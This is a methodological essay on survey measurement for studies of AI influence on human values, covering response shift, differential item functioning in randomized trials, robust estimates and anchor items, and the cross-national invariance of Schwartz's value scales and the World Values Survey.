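Other researchers have matched the parameters to the kinds of shift differently. Gandhi, Ried and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of response shift using two structural equation modeling techniques*, applied Oort's procedure and a related one by Schmitt to SF-36 responses from 909 patients with high blood pressure and coronary artery disease, collected at the start and a year later. Both procedures detected a shift only in physical functioning, with an effect of −0.12 by Oort's method. The shift counted as uniform recalibration under Oort's procedure and as recalibration under Schmitt's, but the two define and test their categories with different parameters. Their agreement is good evidence that the physical functioning scale had changed in some way, but weaker evidence that the patients' standards had changed.

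*Critical examination of current response shift methods*, which compared 11 methods, found that the structural equation approach assumes most people in the sample shift on the same items and in the same direction. If people shift in opposite directions, the shifts could cancel out, as they can with retrospective ratings, and leave the intercept unchanged. At most, the error variance would grow, and the procedure would classify this as patients stretching the scale. This problem is especially likely in studies of chatbots because a chatbot adapts to its user, so one user may become more ambitious and another more content with what she has.

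The second assumption is that only a minority of the items shift. The procedure estimates change in the latent variable from the items that stay constrained. If four out of five achievement items shift together by the same amount relative to their loadings, the model can fit the data best by treating that movement as true change and reporting a shift in the fifth item, which in fact stayed the same. (If all five shift in this way, it finds nothing.)

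*Critical examination* also warns that reprioritization and nonuniform recalibration are easy to confuse. If people start using the ends of the scale more after treatment, the same difference in the latent variable produces a larger difference in their answers. The loading then rises even though nothing has become more important to them.

Another objection is that Oort's procedure assumes the latent variable causes the answers, as *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* (Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues, 2021) points out. This is doubtful for quality of life. Losing friends makes a person's life worse, whereas the model treats a poor social life as a symptom of a low quality of life. The assumption is easier to defend for values. If Ines cares a lot about achievement, that is plausibly why she agrees both that success is important to her and that she wants people to admire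 her abilities.

Critics also disagree about whether a model of group averages can detect response shift at all. Rapkin and Schwartz (2019), in *Advancing quality-of-life research by deepening our understanding of response shift*, argue that the 1999 definition is about changes in how individuals think, so only the study of appraisal, the way people arrive at their answers, fully matches it. Sprangers and colleagues doubt that existing appraisal questionnaires can measure this, because the questionnaires mix up how people judge their quality of life with the quality of life itself. But they agree that researchers can't firmly attribute results from any current quantitative method to a change in meaning. They recommend interviews, for example showing patients their earlier answers and asking them about the differences.

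*Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies, of which 89 contained enough information to show whether response shift affected their conclusions. In 61 of those 89 (69%), taking response shift into account altered the statistical significance of a change, its size category or a decision based on it.

| Method | Studies with enough information | Studies whose conclusions changed |
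|---|---|---|
| Retrospective ratings | 71 | 56 (79%) |
| Structural equation models | 17 | 5 (29%) |

The high overall figure comes mostly from retrospective ratings, which are prone to memory errors. The figure for structural equation models is lower, but only 17 of the 56 studies that used them reported enough to be counted, and those may not be typical. Decisions, such as whether a treatment works or is worth its cost, changed in only 7 of the 89 studies. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues published a correction to the review in August 2026, and anyone who needs the exact counts should check it.

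### Reprioritization when the questions are about values

Suppose Ines rates her work 8 out of 10 and her friendships 4 in both March and April. In March she weights the two equally when she judges her life as a whole, so she rates it 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. In April she gives work three quarters of the weight, so she rates her life 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

A health researcher would want to remove the extra point, because neither the respondent's work nor her friendships improved. A researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot changed her values would be more interested in the weights than in the ratings, and the change in weight from 0.5 to 0.75 would be the study's result. The 1999 definition describes reprioritization as "a change in the respondent's values".

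A study of AI influence should therefore not copy the medical routine of adjusting for all response shifts and reporting only the true change that remains, because the adjustment could remove part of the effect being studied.

How much true change Oort's procedure would mislabel depends on the battery. If achievement and benevolence (caring for the people close to you) are separate latent variables, and someone starts to put achievement first, one latent variable will rise relative to the other, and the procedure will count this as true change. But it can mislabel changes within a single latent variable. Suppose that chatbot users come to care more about success and less about being admired, while two other achievement items stay the same. The average of the latent variable may not move, but the success item will rise and the admiration item will fall, so the procedure will let their intercepts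 differ between the two surveys and report recalibration. That label might be right for a quality-of-life questionnaire, but in a values battery people rate directly how important something is, so a shifted intercept may mean either that their standards changed or that they now care more about one specific thing.

Changed loadings are no easier to interpret. When a loading rises, the item has become more important to the measurement, but not necessarily to the people who answer. A changed loading can also have no effect on the average answers. Its contribution is (λ2 − λ1)κ2, which is zero when the latent average stays at zero. A study that compared only averages would then miss the change.

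A randomized control group can at least show whether the treatment caused the shift. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* re-analysed three trials of a talking therapy. In the trial with chronic fatigue syndrome patients, the loading of the item "Physically, I feel exhausted" fell significantly after treatment in the therapy group (chi-square 10.19 for 1 degree of freedom) but did not change significantly in the control group (0.53). For the therapy researchers this was a complication, though according to the 2026 review it did not affect their conclusions about whether the treatment worked. If a trial of a chatbot found the same pattern in a set of survey questions about values, the AI may have changed what people care about, and researchers should report this separately from the change in the latent average.

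To find out whether priorities really changed, researchers can ask about them directly. In one interview method from medicine, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among those areas. If Ines gave her career 20 points in March and 35 in April, the other areas together must have lost 15. *Critical examination* lists this as a weakness, since a drop in one weight automatically raises others. This is less of a problem for value priorities, which are relative by definition. But the points cannot show whether Ines has come to care more about her career or less about everything else. To find out, the researchers would also need ordinary ratings of each area's importance, which bring back the problem of changing standards.

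## Randomized trials re-analysed item by item

The surgery studies compared patients with their earlier selves. A randomized trial also lets researchers compare treated people with untreated ones, one item at a time. The methods come from educational testing, where people used them to check whether exams were fair.

### Matching people before comparing their answers

Suppose children in two countries take the same mathematics test, and one question is about cricket averages. In the country where people play cricket, 67% of the children get it right, against 42% in the other country. The question may be unfair, or the first group may simply be better at mathematics. To find out, testers compare children from the two countries who are equally good at mathematics. If they still differ on the cricket question, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF). Psychometricians call a difference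 in mathematical ability between the two groups "impact".

Nobody can observe ability directly, so the older methods use the score on the other questions in its place.

| Score on the other questions | Cricket country: right / wrong | Other country: right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 45 / 135 | 2.0 |
| High | 160 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 2.0 |
| All children | 200 / 100 | 125 / 175 | 2.8 |

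The odds are the right answers divided by the wrong ones. Among low scorers they are 40/60 in the cricket country and 45/135 in the other, which is twice as high. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the score groups into one odds ratio:

(40 × 135/280 + 160 × 40/320) ÷ (60 × 45/280 + 40 × 80/320) = 2.0

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The ratio for all children together is higher, at 2.8, because the cricket country also has more high scorers, and that part of the gap is impact. If the question worked the same way in both countries, we would expect about 180 right answers from the cricket country, but there were 200. The accompanying test checks whether chance could explain the extra 20, and here it could not.

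Logistic regression does the same job with an equation:

log odds of a right answer = a + b × score + d × group + e × (score × group)

If d differs from zero, one group has an advantage at every score, which is called uniform DIF. If e differs from zero, the advantage depends on the score, and the DIF is non-uniform. In the example, d is log 2, or about 0.69, and e is 0. In the measurement model, d reflects a difference in the intercept τ and e a difference in the loading λ. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF. If the odds ratio were 2 among low scorers and 0.5 among high scorers, the combined ratio could come out near 1.

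Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that both methods are only as good as the matching score. If several other questions were also about cricket, testers would match children who are not equally good at mathematics. They can remove the suspicious questions from the score and start again, but this works only if the remaining questions are sound. Even then, matching on a score is exactly right only if all the questions have the same loading. Newer methods therefore estimate the latent variable and match on that. Different methods can flag different items as showing DIF, according to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026). Some statistically significant differences are also too small to noticeably affect total scores.

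### The treatment as the group

Testers usually look for DIF between groups that existed beforehand, such as boys and girls. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, instead compared the treatment group of a trial with its control group. With κ for a group's average θ, the expected answers to an item are:

- control group: τ + λκ_C
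- treatment group: τ + λκ_T + c

The treatment therefore raises the average answer by λ(κ_T − κ_C) + c. The difference κ_T − κ_C is the impact, and c is an effect on this item alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike before the treatment, so we know the treatment caused the rise. We cannot tell from random assignment how much of the rise came through θ.

The distinction matters because impact should reappear if researchers measure the same value with different items, whereas c is specific to one item. For example, two trials of a chatbot that talks to people about their careers might each measure achievement with five items that all have a loading of 1.

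| Item | Rise in trial A | Rise in trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Being successful | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Being admired | 0.1 | 0 |
| Showing one's abilities | 0.1 | 0 |
| Getting ahead | 0.1 | 0 |
| Impressing others | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In trial A, the users seem to care slightly more about achievement in general. In trial B, they only agree more with one item, perhaps because the chatbot often used the word "successful", and the researchers would have found no effect if they had left that item out. Someone who read only the averages would draw the same conclusion from both trials.

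When the loadings differ, impact alone raises item scores unequally, in proportion to the loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt turned this into a formal test of the latent variable model in 2022. If the rises are not proportional, the treatment cannot have worked only through the single latent variable the items are supposed to measure. Halpin and Gilbert note that researchers tacitly assume proportional effects whenever they average the items and treat the effect on that average as an effect on the latent variable. They add that Bechger and Maris anticipated the theorem behind the test in 2015.

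Failing such a test does not always make the average wrong. Suppose that the impact is 0.1, that c is +0.3 for the success item and −0.3 for the admiration item, and that the other three items have no effect of their own. The five rises are then 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their average is still 0.1. Psychometricians call this cancelling DIF. A large trial would fail an invariance test here even though its estimate of the impact is correct. (Item-specific effects can also cancel the impact itself, and then the average does not move.)

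### The plain average and the robust estimate

Test developers who find a question with DIF can drop it before the exam. In a trial, DIF caused by the treatment appears only once the trial is over, and dropping items then would let researchers choose their result. The usual item-by-item tests can also fail badly when more than a fifth of the items are biased in the same direction. Halpin and Gilbert therefore keep all the items and test, in five steps, whether the biased ones affect the conclusion.

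1. Fit the measurement model separately in the treatment and control groups, setting the average θ to zero in each. The whole effect of the treatment then appears in the intercepts.
2. For each item, divide the difference between the two intercepts by the loading in the control group. The result is the impact plus c/λ, so all items with c = 0 give the same number.
3. Take the plain average of these numbers. This corresponds to what most trials report.
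4. Calculate a robust estimate, which is a weighted average that gives less weight to items far from the centre and none to outliers. Because the centre moves as the weights change, repeat this until it settles.
5. Subtract the robust estimate from the plain average and compare the difference with its standard error.

The weight of an item at distance u from the centre is proportional to (1 − (u/k)²)² and is zero beyond the cutoff k. The cutoff depends on how precisely the researchers can estimate that item's effect. Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 for every item in trial B. The success item, at 0.5, gets no weight and the other four get full weight, so the robust estimate is 0, while the plain average is 0.1. An item at 0.1, halfway to the cutoff, would have a relative weight of 0.56.

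In large samples, the robust estimate settles on the value shared by the most items. If all the biased items are off by the same amount, the estimate is correct as long as fewer than half of all items are biased. If each is off by a different amount, two unbiased items are enough in theory. But in Halpin and Gilbert's simulations, which had 16 items and 500 people per group, the estimate became unreliable once about half the items were biased, even when the bias varied from item to item.

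When most items are biased, the robust estimate describes the biased items. In one simulation with a true impact of 0.4, the robust estimate approached 0 when most items did not reflect the impact at all. It still differed from the plain average, so the test could still show that the result depended on the choice of items, but the difference had the wrong sign. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a significant result whether the plain average is too high or too low. In a South African trial with 62 reading items, a few items showed large positive effects while the overall effect was slightly negative. Either the programme worked but most items did not reflect it, or it did not work and those few items were exceptions.

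If every item is biased by the same amount relative to its loading, the two estimates agree and the test finds nothing.

### Results from education and health trials

Halpin and Gilbert applied the test to 34 datasets from 22 trials of educational programmes in 13 countries. The two estimates differed significantly at the 95% confidence level in 8 datasets, 3 of which came from a single study, and at the 80% level in 15. In 13 datasets at least a tenth of the items got no weight, and in 11 every item got some. Most of the trials therefore showed no clear sign that their result depended on a few items, though the smaller ones might have been too small to detect it.

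Effects that vary between items are more common than effects that distort the average. According to Halpin and Gilbert, an analysis of 73 outcome measures from 46 trials in education, economics and health found that effects varied significantly between items in 46 of the measures. A later version of that analysis, *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* (Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues, 2024), covers 75 datasets from 48 trials and focuses on the consequences of this variation.

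One consequence concerns precision. Researchers who chose five items to measure achievement could have chosen five others. If the treatment affects each item differently, another choice would have given another result, and the usual standard error ignores this. Gilbert and colleagues calculate a larger one:

standard error = √(V + σ²/I)

Here V is the square of the usual standard error, σ is the standard deviation of the item effects, and I is the number of items. In the most extreme dataset, the standard error became more than four times as large, which is like losing more than fifteen sixteenths of the sample. In a less extreme example, an effect of 0.3 with a usual standard error of 0.1 is clearly significant, but it stops being significant if σ is above 0.52 on a 20-item test or above 0.37 on a 10-item test.

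Recruiting more people makes V smaller but leaves σ²/I as it is. This is a serious problem for studies that give thousands of people a handful of questions online. With four items and a σ of 0.2, the standard error cannot fall below 0.2/√4 = 0.1, so an effect smaller than about 0.2 would not be significant even with a million respondents. (Researchers who only want to draw conclusions about those four sentences can ignore this.)

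In *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials*, Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues (2023) used simulations to study the same uncertainty in 15 education trials from low- and middle-income countries, with more than seven million answers. For each test, they drew 5,000 new sets of item effects from the ones they had estimated and recalculated the trial's result each time. Of the trials with a significant effect, 41% had item effects so uneven that the true effect could have been zero. In one extreme case, a single item accounted for nearly 40% of the effect.

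In Halpin and Gilbert's sample, effects were 0.30 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers had developed themselves than on tests developed independently. Adjusting for the difference between the plain and robust estimates reduced this gap to 0.16, and it was no longer significant. That drop probably overstates the role of biased items, because the plain estimate is part of both the effect and the difference used to explain it. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) adjusted instead for the spread of the item effects in a larger sample of 54 outcomes from 32 trials, and the gap fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

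The average spread of effects across test items was 0.2 for tests developed by researchers and 0.1 for independent ones. Researchers may include items that suit their programme without being able to predict which ones will show the largest effects. In one American reading programme, the average effect on a vocabulary test was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the effect on the word "settle" was over 3, even though the programme had reportedly not taught that word directly.

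Uneven item effects can also mislead researchers about who was influenced. Suppose a chatbot makes everyone more likely to agree with the mildest achievement items, such as "I like to do my work well". Ambitious people already agreed with these, so total scores will rise mostly among less ambitious people, and the chatbot will seem to have influenced them more. *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, by Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, shows that researchers need the answers to individual items, not just total scores, to tell whether a treatment affected some people more or some items more. In a trial of a reading programme for second-grade pupils, the benefit seemed to depend on how well the children had read beforehand. The item data showed that this pattern came from a correlation between how easy an item was and how much the programme affected it.

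### Why every method needs an assumption about the items

As shown earlier, a change of standard that moves all items in proportion to their loadings looks exactly like a change in θ. A control group does not solve this problem. Write d for the impact, κ_T − κ_C. The effect on an item is λd + c, and for any number m,

λd + c = λ(d + m) + (c − λm)

So we can add m to the impact and subtract λm from every item-specific effect without changing any predicted answer. If each c equals λm, the item-specific effects disappear and the impact seems to be d + m.

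This is true of the whole pattern of answers as well as the averages, because we can move everyone in the treatment group along the θ scale by the same amount m. With a larger sample, we would only measure the same ambiguous pattern more precisely.

To get an answer, researchers have to assume something about the items. The simplest assumption is that the treatment had no specific effect on one particular item, called the anchor. Setting c = 0 for that item leaves only one possible value of m. Wallin and Huang use a five-item example to show what happens if the anchor is wrong. In it, all loadings are 1, the treatment did not change θ, and the true item-specific effects are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8.

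| Assumption | Estimated impact | Estimated item-specific effects |
|---|---|---|
| No specific effect on item 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Item-specific effects average zero | 0.28 | −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52 |
| No specific effect on item 5 | 0.8 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. Researchers implicitly assume the second row when they report the plain average. Halpin and Gilbert's robust estimate would give the first row in a large enough sample, because three items agree. The first row is correct here, but only because I specified that θ had not changed. The third row could also describe a real trial, if people came to care much more about achievement while a response shift made them judge themselves more strictly on the first three items.

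Some methods choose the anchors from the data. They may start with all the items, remove those that show DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing. Others look for the solution with the fewest or smallest item-specific effects, or assume that these effects are all small and scattered around zero. These approaches are reasonable when most items are sound, but Wallin and Huang stress that the answers alone cannot justify that assumption. The set of anchors may stop changing and still be wrong. Ordinary confidence intervals also tend to be misleading after such a search, because they treat the anchors as if they had been known in advance.

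Bechger and Maris proposed looking at pairs of items instead, because differences between items do not depend on the anchor. In every row of the table, the effect on item 5 is 0.8 larger than the effect on item 1. The treatment therefore affected the two items differently, but we cannot tell which of them it affected in a way that θ does not explain. Even if two items rise equally, neither is necessarily a good anchor, since both could be biased by the same amount.

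### Item-specific effects worth knowing about

DIF is usually a fault to correct in an exam, but in a trial it may be part of the treatment's effect. Gilbert and colleagues describe an analysis of SSRI antidepressants, which had their strongest effect on questionnaire items about mood and a weaker effect on items about physical symptoms such as loss of appetite. This fits what researchers know about how the drugs act on the brain. Whether an item was about mood explained about half of the variation in effects between items. A doctor would learn more from these item effects than from the average effect, especially since the results also suggested that the drugs could make some symptoms worse.

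In a trial that promoted mask-wearing in Bangladesh, by contrast, the effects on the various symptoms of COVID-19 were nearly the same. This is plausible because the infection causes all the symptoms, so a mask that prevents it prevents them all. A chatbot that influences values might work like the mask and change how much people care about achievement as a whole, or it might work more like the antidepressants and change their view of one part of achievement.

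Item-specific effects can have less interesting causes. Participants may work out which answers the researchers hope for. They may also interpret some items differently after the treatment. This is a form of response shift, for which Gilbert and colleagues cite Olivera-Aguilar and Rikoon. If this happens only in the treatment group, a comparison of total scores can show an effect where there was none, or hide a real one.

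Whether such a shift is an error depends on what the treatment was for. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* points out that psychological treatments often try to change patients' frame of reference. In the fatigue trial, the loading of the exhaustion item changed, which a psychometrician would call non-uniform DIF caused by the treatment. But a therapist might hope that patients who have learned to think differently about their fatigue will also answer questions about it differently.

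Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from the statistics alone, but a written prediction can help. Before the trial, they might write down that a chatbot about careers should affect the items on success and getting ahead more than those on admiration. If the results match, chance is a less likely explanation. They can include the prediction in the model by letting the treatment's average effect differ between the groups of items.

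### Trials in which the treatment is an AI

The same analysis applies to a trial in which people use a chatbot for a month, such as the comparison suggested earlier between a chatbot that discusses people's ambitions and one that only helps with recipes. The researchers give both groups the same values questionnaire, estimate an effect for each item, and compare the plain average of those effects with the robust estimate.

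The main practical obstacle is having too few items per value. Suppose a questionnaire measures achievement with two items, and one rises by 0.5 while the other does not move. With no majority among the items, the robust estimate cannot show whether achievement became more important and the second item failed to reflect it, or only the first item changed. Gilbert and colleagues suggest at least 500 people and 20 items for their model, and few researchers will want to ask 20 questions about a single value. But even five or six items would be much better than two, especially if some come from a questionnaire written by other people.

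In chatbot trials, unlike most education trials, researchers can keep a complete record of the treatment. Before looking at the survey answers, they could search the conversations for each item's words and topics. Achievement items whose words and topics never came up would be the best candidates for anchors. If the chatbot talked constantly about success and never about admiration, but both items rose in proportion to their loadings, overlap in wording could not easily explain the result. If only the success item rose, the researchers should report an effect on that item and be cautious about claiming one on achievement.

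An anchor chosen in this way could still be wrong. The chatbot's stories about hard-working founders might make Ines rate herself lower on every achievement item, including those the conversations never mentioned. The chatbot could also make her more inclined to agree with statements of any kind. Adding items on unrelated values would help detect the second problem, because her scores on those items would rise too.

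Many studies of AI use have no random assignment and compare heavy users with light ones. Researchers can still test for DIF, but the estimated impact will include any differences in values that existed before people started using AI. They also don't need to divide people into two groups, because moderated nonlinear factor analysis, one of the methods Wallin and Huang review, can relate hours of use to the average θ and to each item's intercept and loading. This method still needs enough sound items to fix the scale.

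A chatbot that adapts to its users may move them in opposite directions, so that the effects cancel out. Researchers can use mixture models to look for groups of users who moved differently, based only on the pattern of answers. But they would again have to read the conversations to find out whether the groups reflect two kinds of influence or just two ways of using the answer scale.

Some studies measure their outcome with a single question. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a way to test even one item for DIF from how people use its answer categories, but recommends this only when a longer scale is unavailable. The method might show, for example, that chatbot users had started to avoid the highest category. But if the chatbot made people more willing to choose every higher category to the same extent, their answers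 would look the same as if θ had risen, and there would be no second item to compare them with.

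## Surveys of human values across countries

Researchers who want several good items per value can borrow them from surveys that have already run in many countries. Two especially likely sources for studies of AI influence are the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz based on his theory of values, and the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys on family, religion, politics and many other topics. People in Ghana and Finland probably differ more in how they read a question than the same person does from one month to the next, so international data are a hard test of the items. The items have done poorly on these tests, and researchers now disagree about whether a measure of values needs to pass them.

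### Schwartz's circle of values

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes a theory that starts from three requirements of human survival: satisfying bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups going. Schwartz derived ten values from these and arranged them in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, and security, which sits next to power. A person can often pursue neighbouring values with the same action, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, if Ines opens a practice, she may gain both success and influence, but she will have fewer evenings for her friends. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

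The revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, measures each of the 19 values with three items, 57 in all. Each item describes a person in one sentence. The three achievement items are about a woman who finds it important to have ambitions, to be successful, and to have people recognize what she achieves. (Men get a version about a man.) Respondents again tick a box numbered from 1 to 6 to show how much this person is like them. Their achievement score is the average of the three answers, so answers of 5, 4 and 3 give a score of 4.

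Only two of the six boxes express dissimilarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important, so the scale needs finer distinctions at the upper end. They also explain that respondents compare the other person with themselves, and not the reverse, because this keeps their attention on the other person's goals. Since the description supplies part of the standard for the comparison, it may protect the answers a little from recalibration. But Ines still has to decide how much ambition counts as "important", and the founders in the chatbot's stories could affect her decision.

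Researchers could also use the circle to check an apparent change. According to Schwartz, anything related to one value is usually less and less related to the others as you move around the circle in either direction. Religiosity, for example, tends to be most associated with tradition and least with hedonism. If a chatbot really made achievement more important to people, we might expect power to become slightly more important too, and universalism or benevolence less so.

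### Subtracting each person's mean rating

Researchers correct for response style by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores, which is called centring. Schwartz also recommends centring because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a value's importance relative to the others matters more than its absolute rating. The PVQ-RR collects only ratings, and centring turns them into value priorities.

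A centred score can change even when the answers behind it do not. Here are invented scores for Ines, with only four values to keep the arithmetic short:

| Value | March, raw | April, raw | March, centred | April, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Benevolence | 5 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

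Ines gave achievement the same rating both times, but its centred score fell by a full point because the other three ratings rose. Achievement became less important to her only relative to the other values.

With 19 values, the effect is smaller if only one of them changes. A rise of 0.5 in achievement raises the average by 0.5/19, or about 0.03, so the centred achievement score rises by 0.47 and each of the others falls by 0.03. But if ten values rise by 0.5, the average rises by about 0.26, and the centred scores of the nine unchanged values each fall by that amount.

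Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, question whether a person's average rating across values reflects only their response style. They suggest that people who rate many values highly may be more guided by values in general. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, the average rating correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life and at .24 with feeling positive about oneself, but only at .07 with attending religious services. They take this as support for their view. However, the pattern would look much the same if some people simply agreed more readily with favourable statements, because that habit would have less effect on answers about attending services.

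Centring also changed correlations with other variables. The correlation between valuing tradition and rating one's own health as good went from −.10 to −.22. A study of chatbot users should therefore report both raw and centred scores. If achievement rises in both, the rise is hard to explain by a general habit of ticking higher boxes or by a fall in the other values.

### Invariance across countries and over time

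Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR between 2017 and 2020 with 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, in 32 language versions. They used raw ratings and divided the 19 values into four sets of neighbours. The table gives the comparative fit index at each level of invariance. The usual limit is a drop of about 0.01 from one level to the next.

| Set of values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
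| Self-transcendence (such as benevolence and universalism) | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change (such as self-direction) | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation (such as tradition and security) | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement (achievement and power), adjusted | .963 | .942 | .820 |

The first three sets reached the metric level, but none of the four reached the scalar level. The drops at the last step, between 0.07 and 0.12, are too large to be explained by a strict cut-off, so average scores from the 49 groups cannot safely be compared. Schwartz and Cieciuch think it is legitimate to compare which values rank highest in each group. That seems too lenient, because a lower intercept for tradition in one country also lowers tradition's position in that country's ranking.

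Self-enhancement, the set that includes Ines's success item, did worst. It failed even at the configural level until the researchers allowed for similar wording in two pairs of items, including the pair about having ambitions and being successful. The three achievement items are also only moderately internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha that averaged .60 and exceeded that figure in 27 of the 49 groups. The model fitted less well in less developed societies, where Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that people distinguish less finely between kinds of self-interest.

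Questionnaires measure values more consistently across smaller or more similar sets of countries. An earlier version of the 19-value questionnaire reached full or partial scalar invariance for ten values across most of eight Westernized countries. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the PVQ-RR measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China. With the weaker 21-item version in the European Social Survey, researchers could separate only seven values, which were comparable across countries at the metric but not the scalar level (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*).

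Leitgöb and colleagues report that strict tests often fail over time too, particularly when researchers compare many dates or dates far apart. A study that surveys the same people twice within a month avoids some of the usual causes, such as translation and differences between national institutions, so failure across 49 groups is no reason to expect failure in such a study. But a pass over an ordinary month wouldn't show that the items still measure the same thing when people have spent the time between surveys talking to a chatbot about the topics the items cover.

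### Approximate invariance

When strict tests fail, researchers often use methods that tolerate some differences. Bayesian approximate invariance lets each group's loadings and intercepts deviate slightly from the average across groups. The researcher sets in advance how large these deviations are likely to be by choosing their variance. A variance of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the loadings and intercepts should lie within 0.2 of their averages.

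According to *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, early work suggested that a variance of 0.05 was harmless, but later simulations indicated that ranking countries correctly may require a variance of 0.005 to 0.01. An intercept shift of 0.2 boxes may be unimportant when two countries differ by a whole box, but in a study of AI influence it could be larger than the effect. The method also works best when the deviations are small and cancel out, whereas a chatbot might push several intercepts the same way.

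Alignment instead assumes that most loadings and intercepts are equal across groups and only a few differ noticeably. It starts from the configural model and searches for the group averages and variances that leave as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible. The method is similar to the robust estimate from randomized trials, and it has the same weakness when most items shift together.

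*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* applied these methods to 60 countries in the sixth round of the World Values Survey. One set of items measured whether people associate democracy with things like free elections and equal rights for women. It failed both the strict test for comparing averages and the Bayesian test, but alignment gave reasonably precise country averages. A second set measured whether people think things like military rule can be part of democracy. These items failed even at the configural level. The article still defends them as a usable measure, arguing that the items need not correlate with each other. That argument comes from a dispute about the best-known index based on the survey.

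### The dispute over emancipative values

The World Values Survey has covered around 100 countries, with up to 90% of the world's population. The political scientist Christian Welzel used twelve of its questions to measure what he calls emancipative values, roughly the wish for people to be free to choose how they live. The questions form four groups of three. Respondents, for example, rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, and say whether men make better political leaders than women and whether children should learn obedience. Researchers convert each answer to a score between 0 and 1, average the scores within each group, and average the four results.

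The index did badly in invariance tests. In Rudnev (2016), *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, a survey methodologist recalls trying with a colleague to test a closely related index across countries. The models did not converge because the items behaved so differently from country to country. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, argued that the index's measurement model was misspecified.

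Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that such tests apply the wrong standard. They argued that the parts of an index may not correlate among individuals even when the index correlates strongly with other variables across countries, and they wanted these external correlations to become the main criterion of validity. On this view, the parts can also substitute for each other. One country may score 0.6 mainly because its people accept divorce and abortion, and another mainly because its people support equality for women, but both scores count as the same amount of emancipation.

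A second argument, made by Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) in *Non-Invariance?*, is arithmetical: correlations are distorted when a country's average is close to either end of the answer scale. Suppose that in one country half the people accept divorce and half accept abortion. If they are the same people, the two answers correlate perfectly. In another country, 95% accept divorce and half accept abortion. The correlation between the yes-or-no answers there cannot exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. An invariance test may then fail even though people in both countries understood the questions in the same way.

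Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, made three objections. First, Welzel and his colleagues had not given enough theoretical reasons for treating values as the sum of their parts, or discussed how hard such indexes are to validate. Second, statistical models for ordered categories can handle the ends of the scale. In the divorce example, such a model would assume that people accept divorce to varying degrees and say yes above some threshold, and it would recover the strong relation behind the weak correlation. Third, using external links to validate an index presupposes that its scores are comparable.

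The last objection is the most serious. Suppose the people of five countries are equally emancipative and equally content, but differ in how readily they choose high numbers. If this habit adds 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the countries' average scores on both scales, the two sets of averages will correlate perfectly, which will look like strong evidence that the scales are valid. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) supported this point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* with two simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and data on one part of Welzel's own index. They agreed, however, that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions.

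In their reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel and his co-authors offered a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed scales are enough to produce failures. They maintained that such failures had not harmed the index's ability to explain and predict.

A failed invariance test does not by itself show that people understood the questions differently, but sometimes they did. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, describe a survey item about pride in one's country's social security system that failed such a test. A researcher asked respondents what they had been thinking of and found that people in different countries meant different things by "social security system". Follow-up questions like this can separate a difference in meaning from an effect of the scale, which neither a fit index nor a correlation with other variables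 can do.

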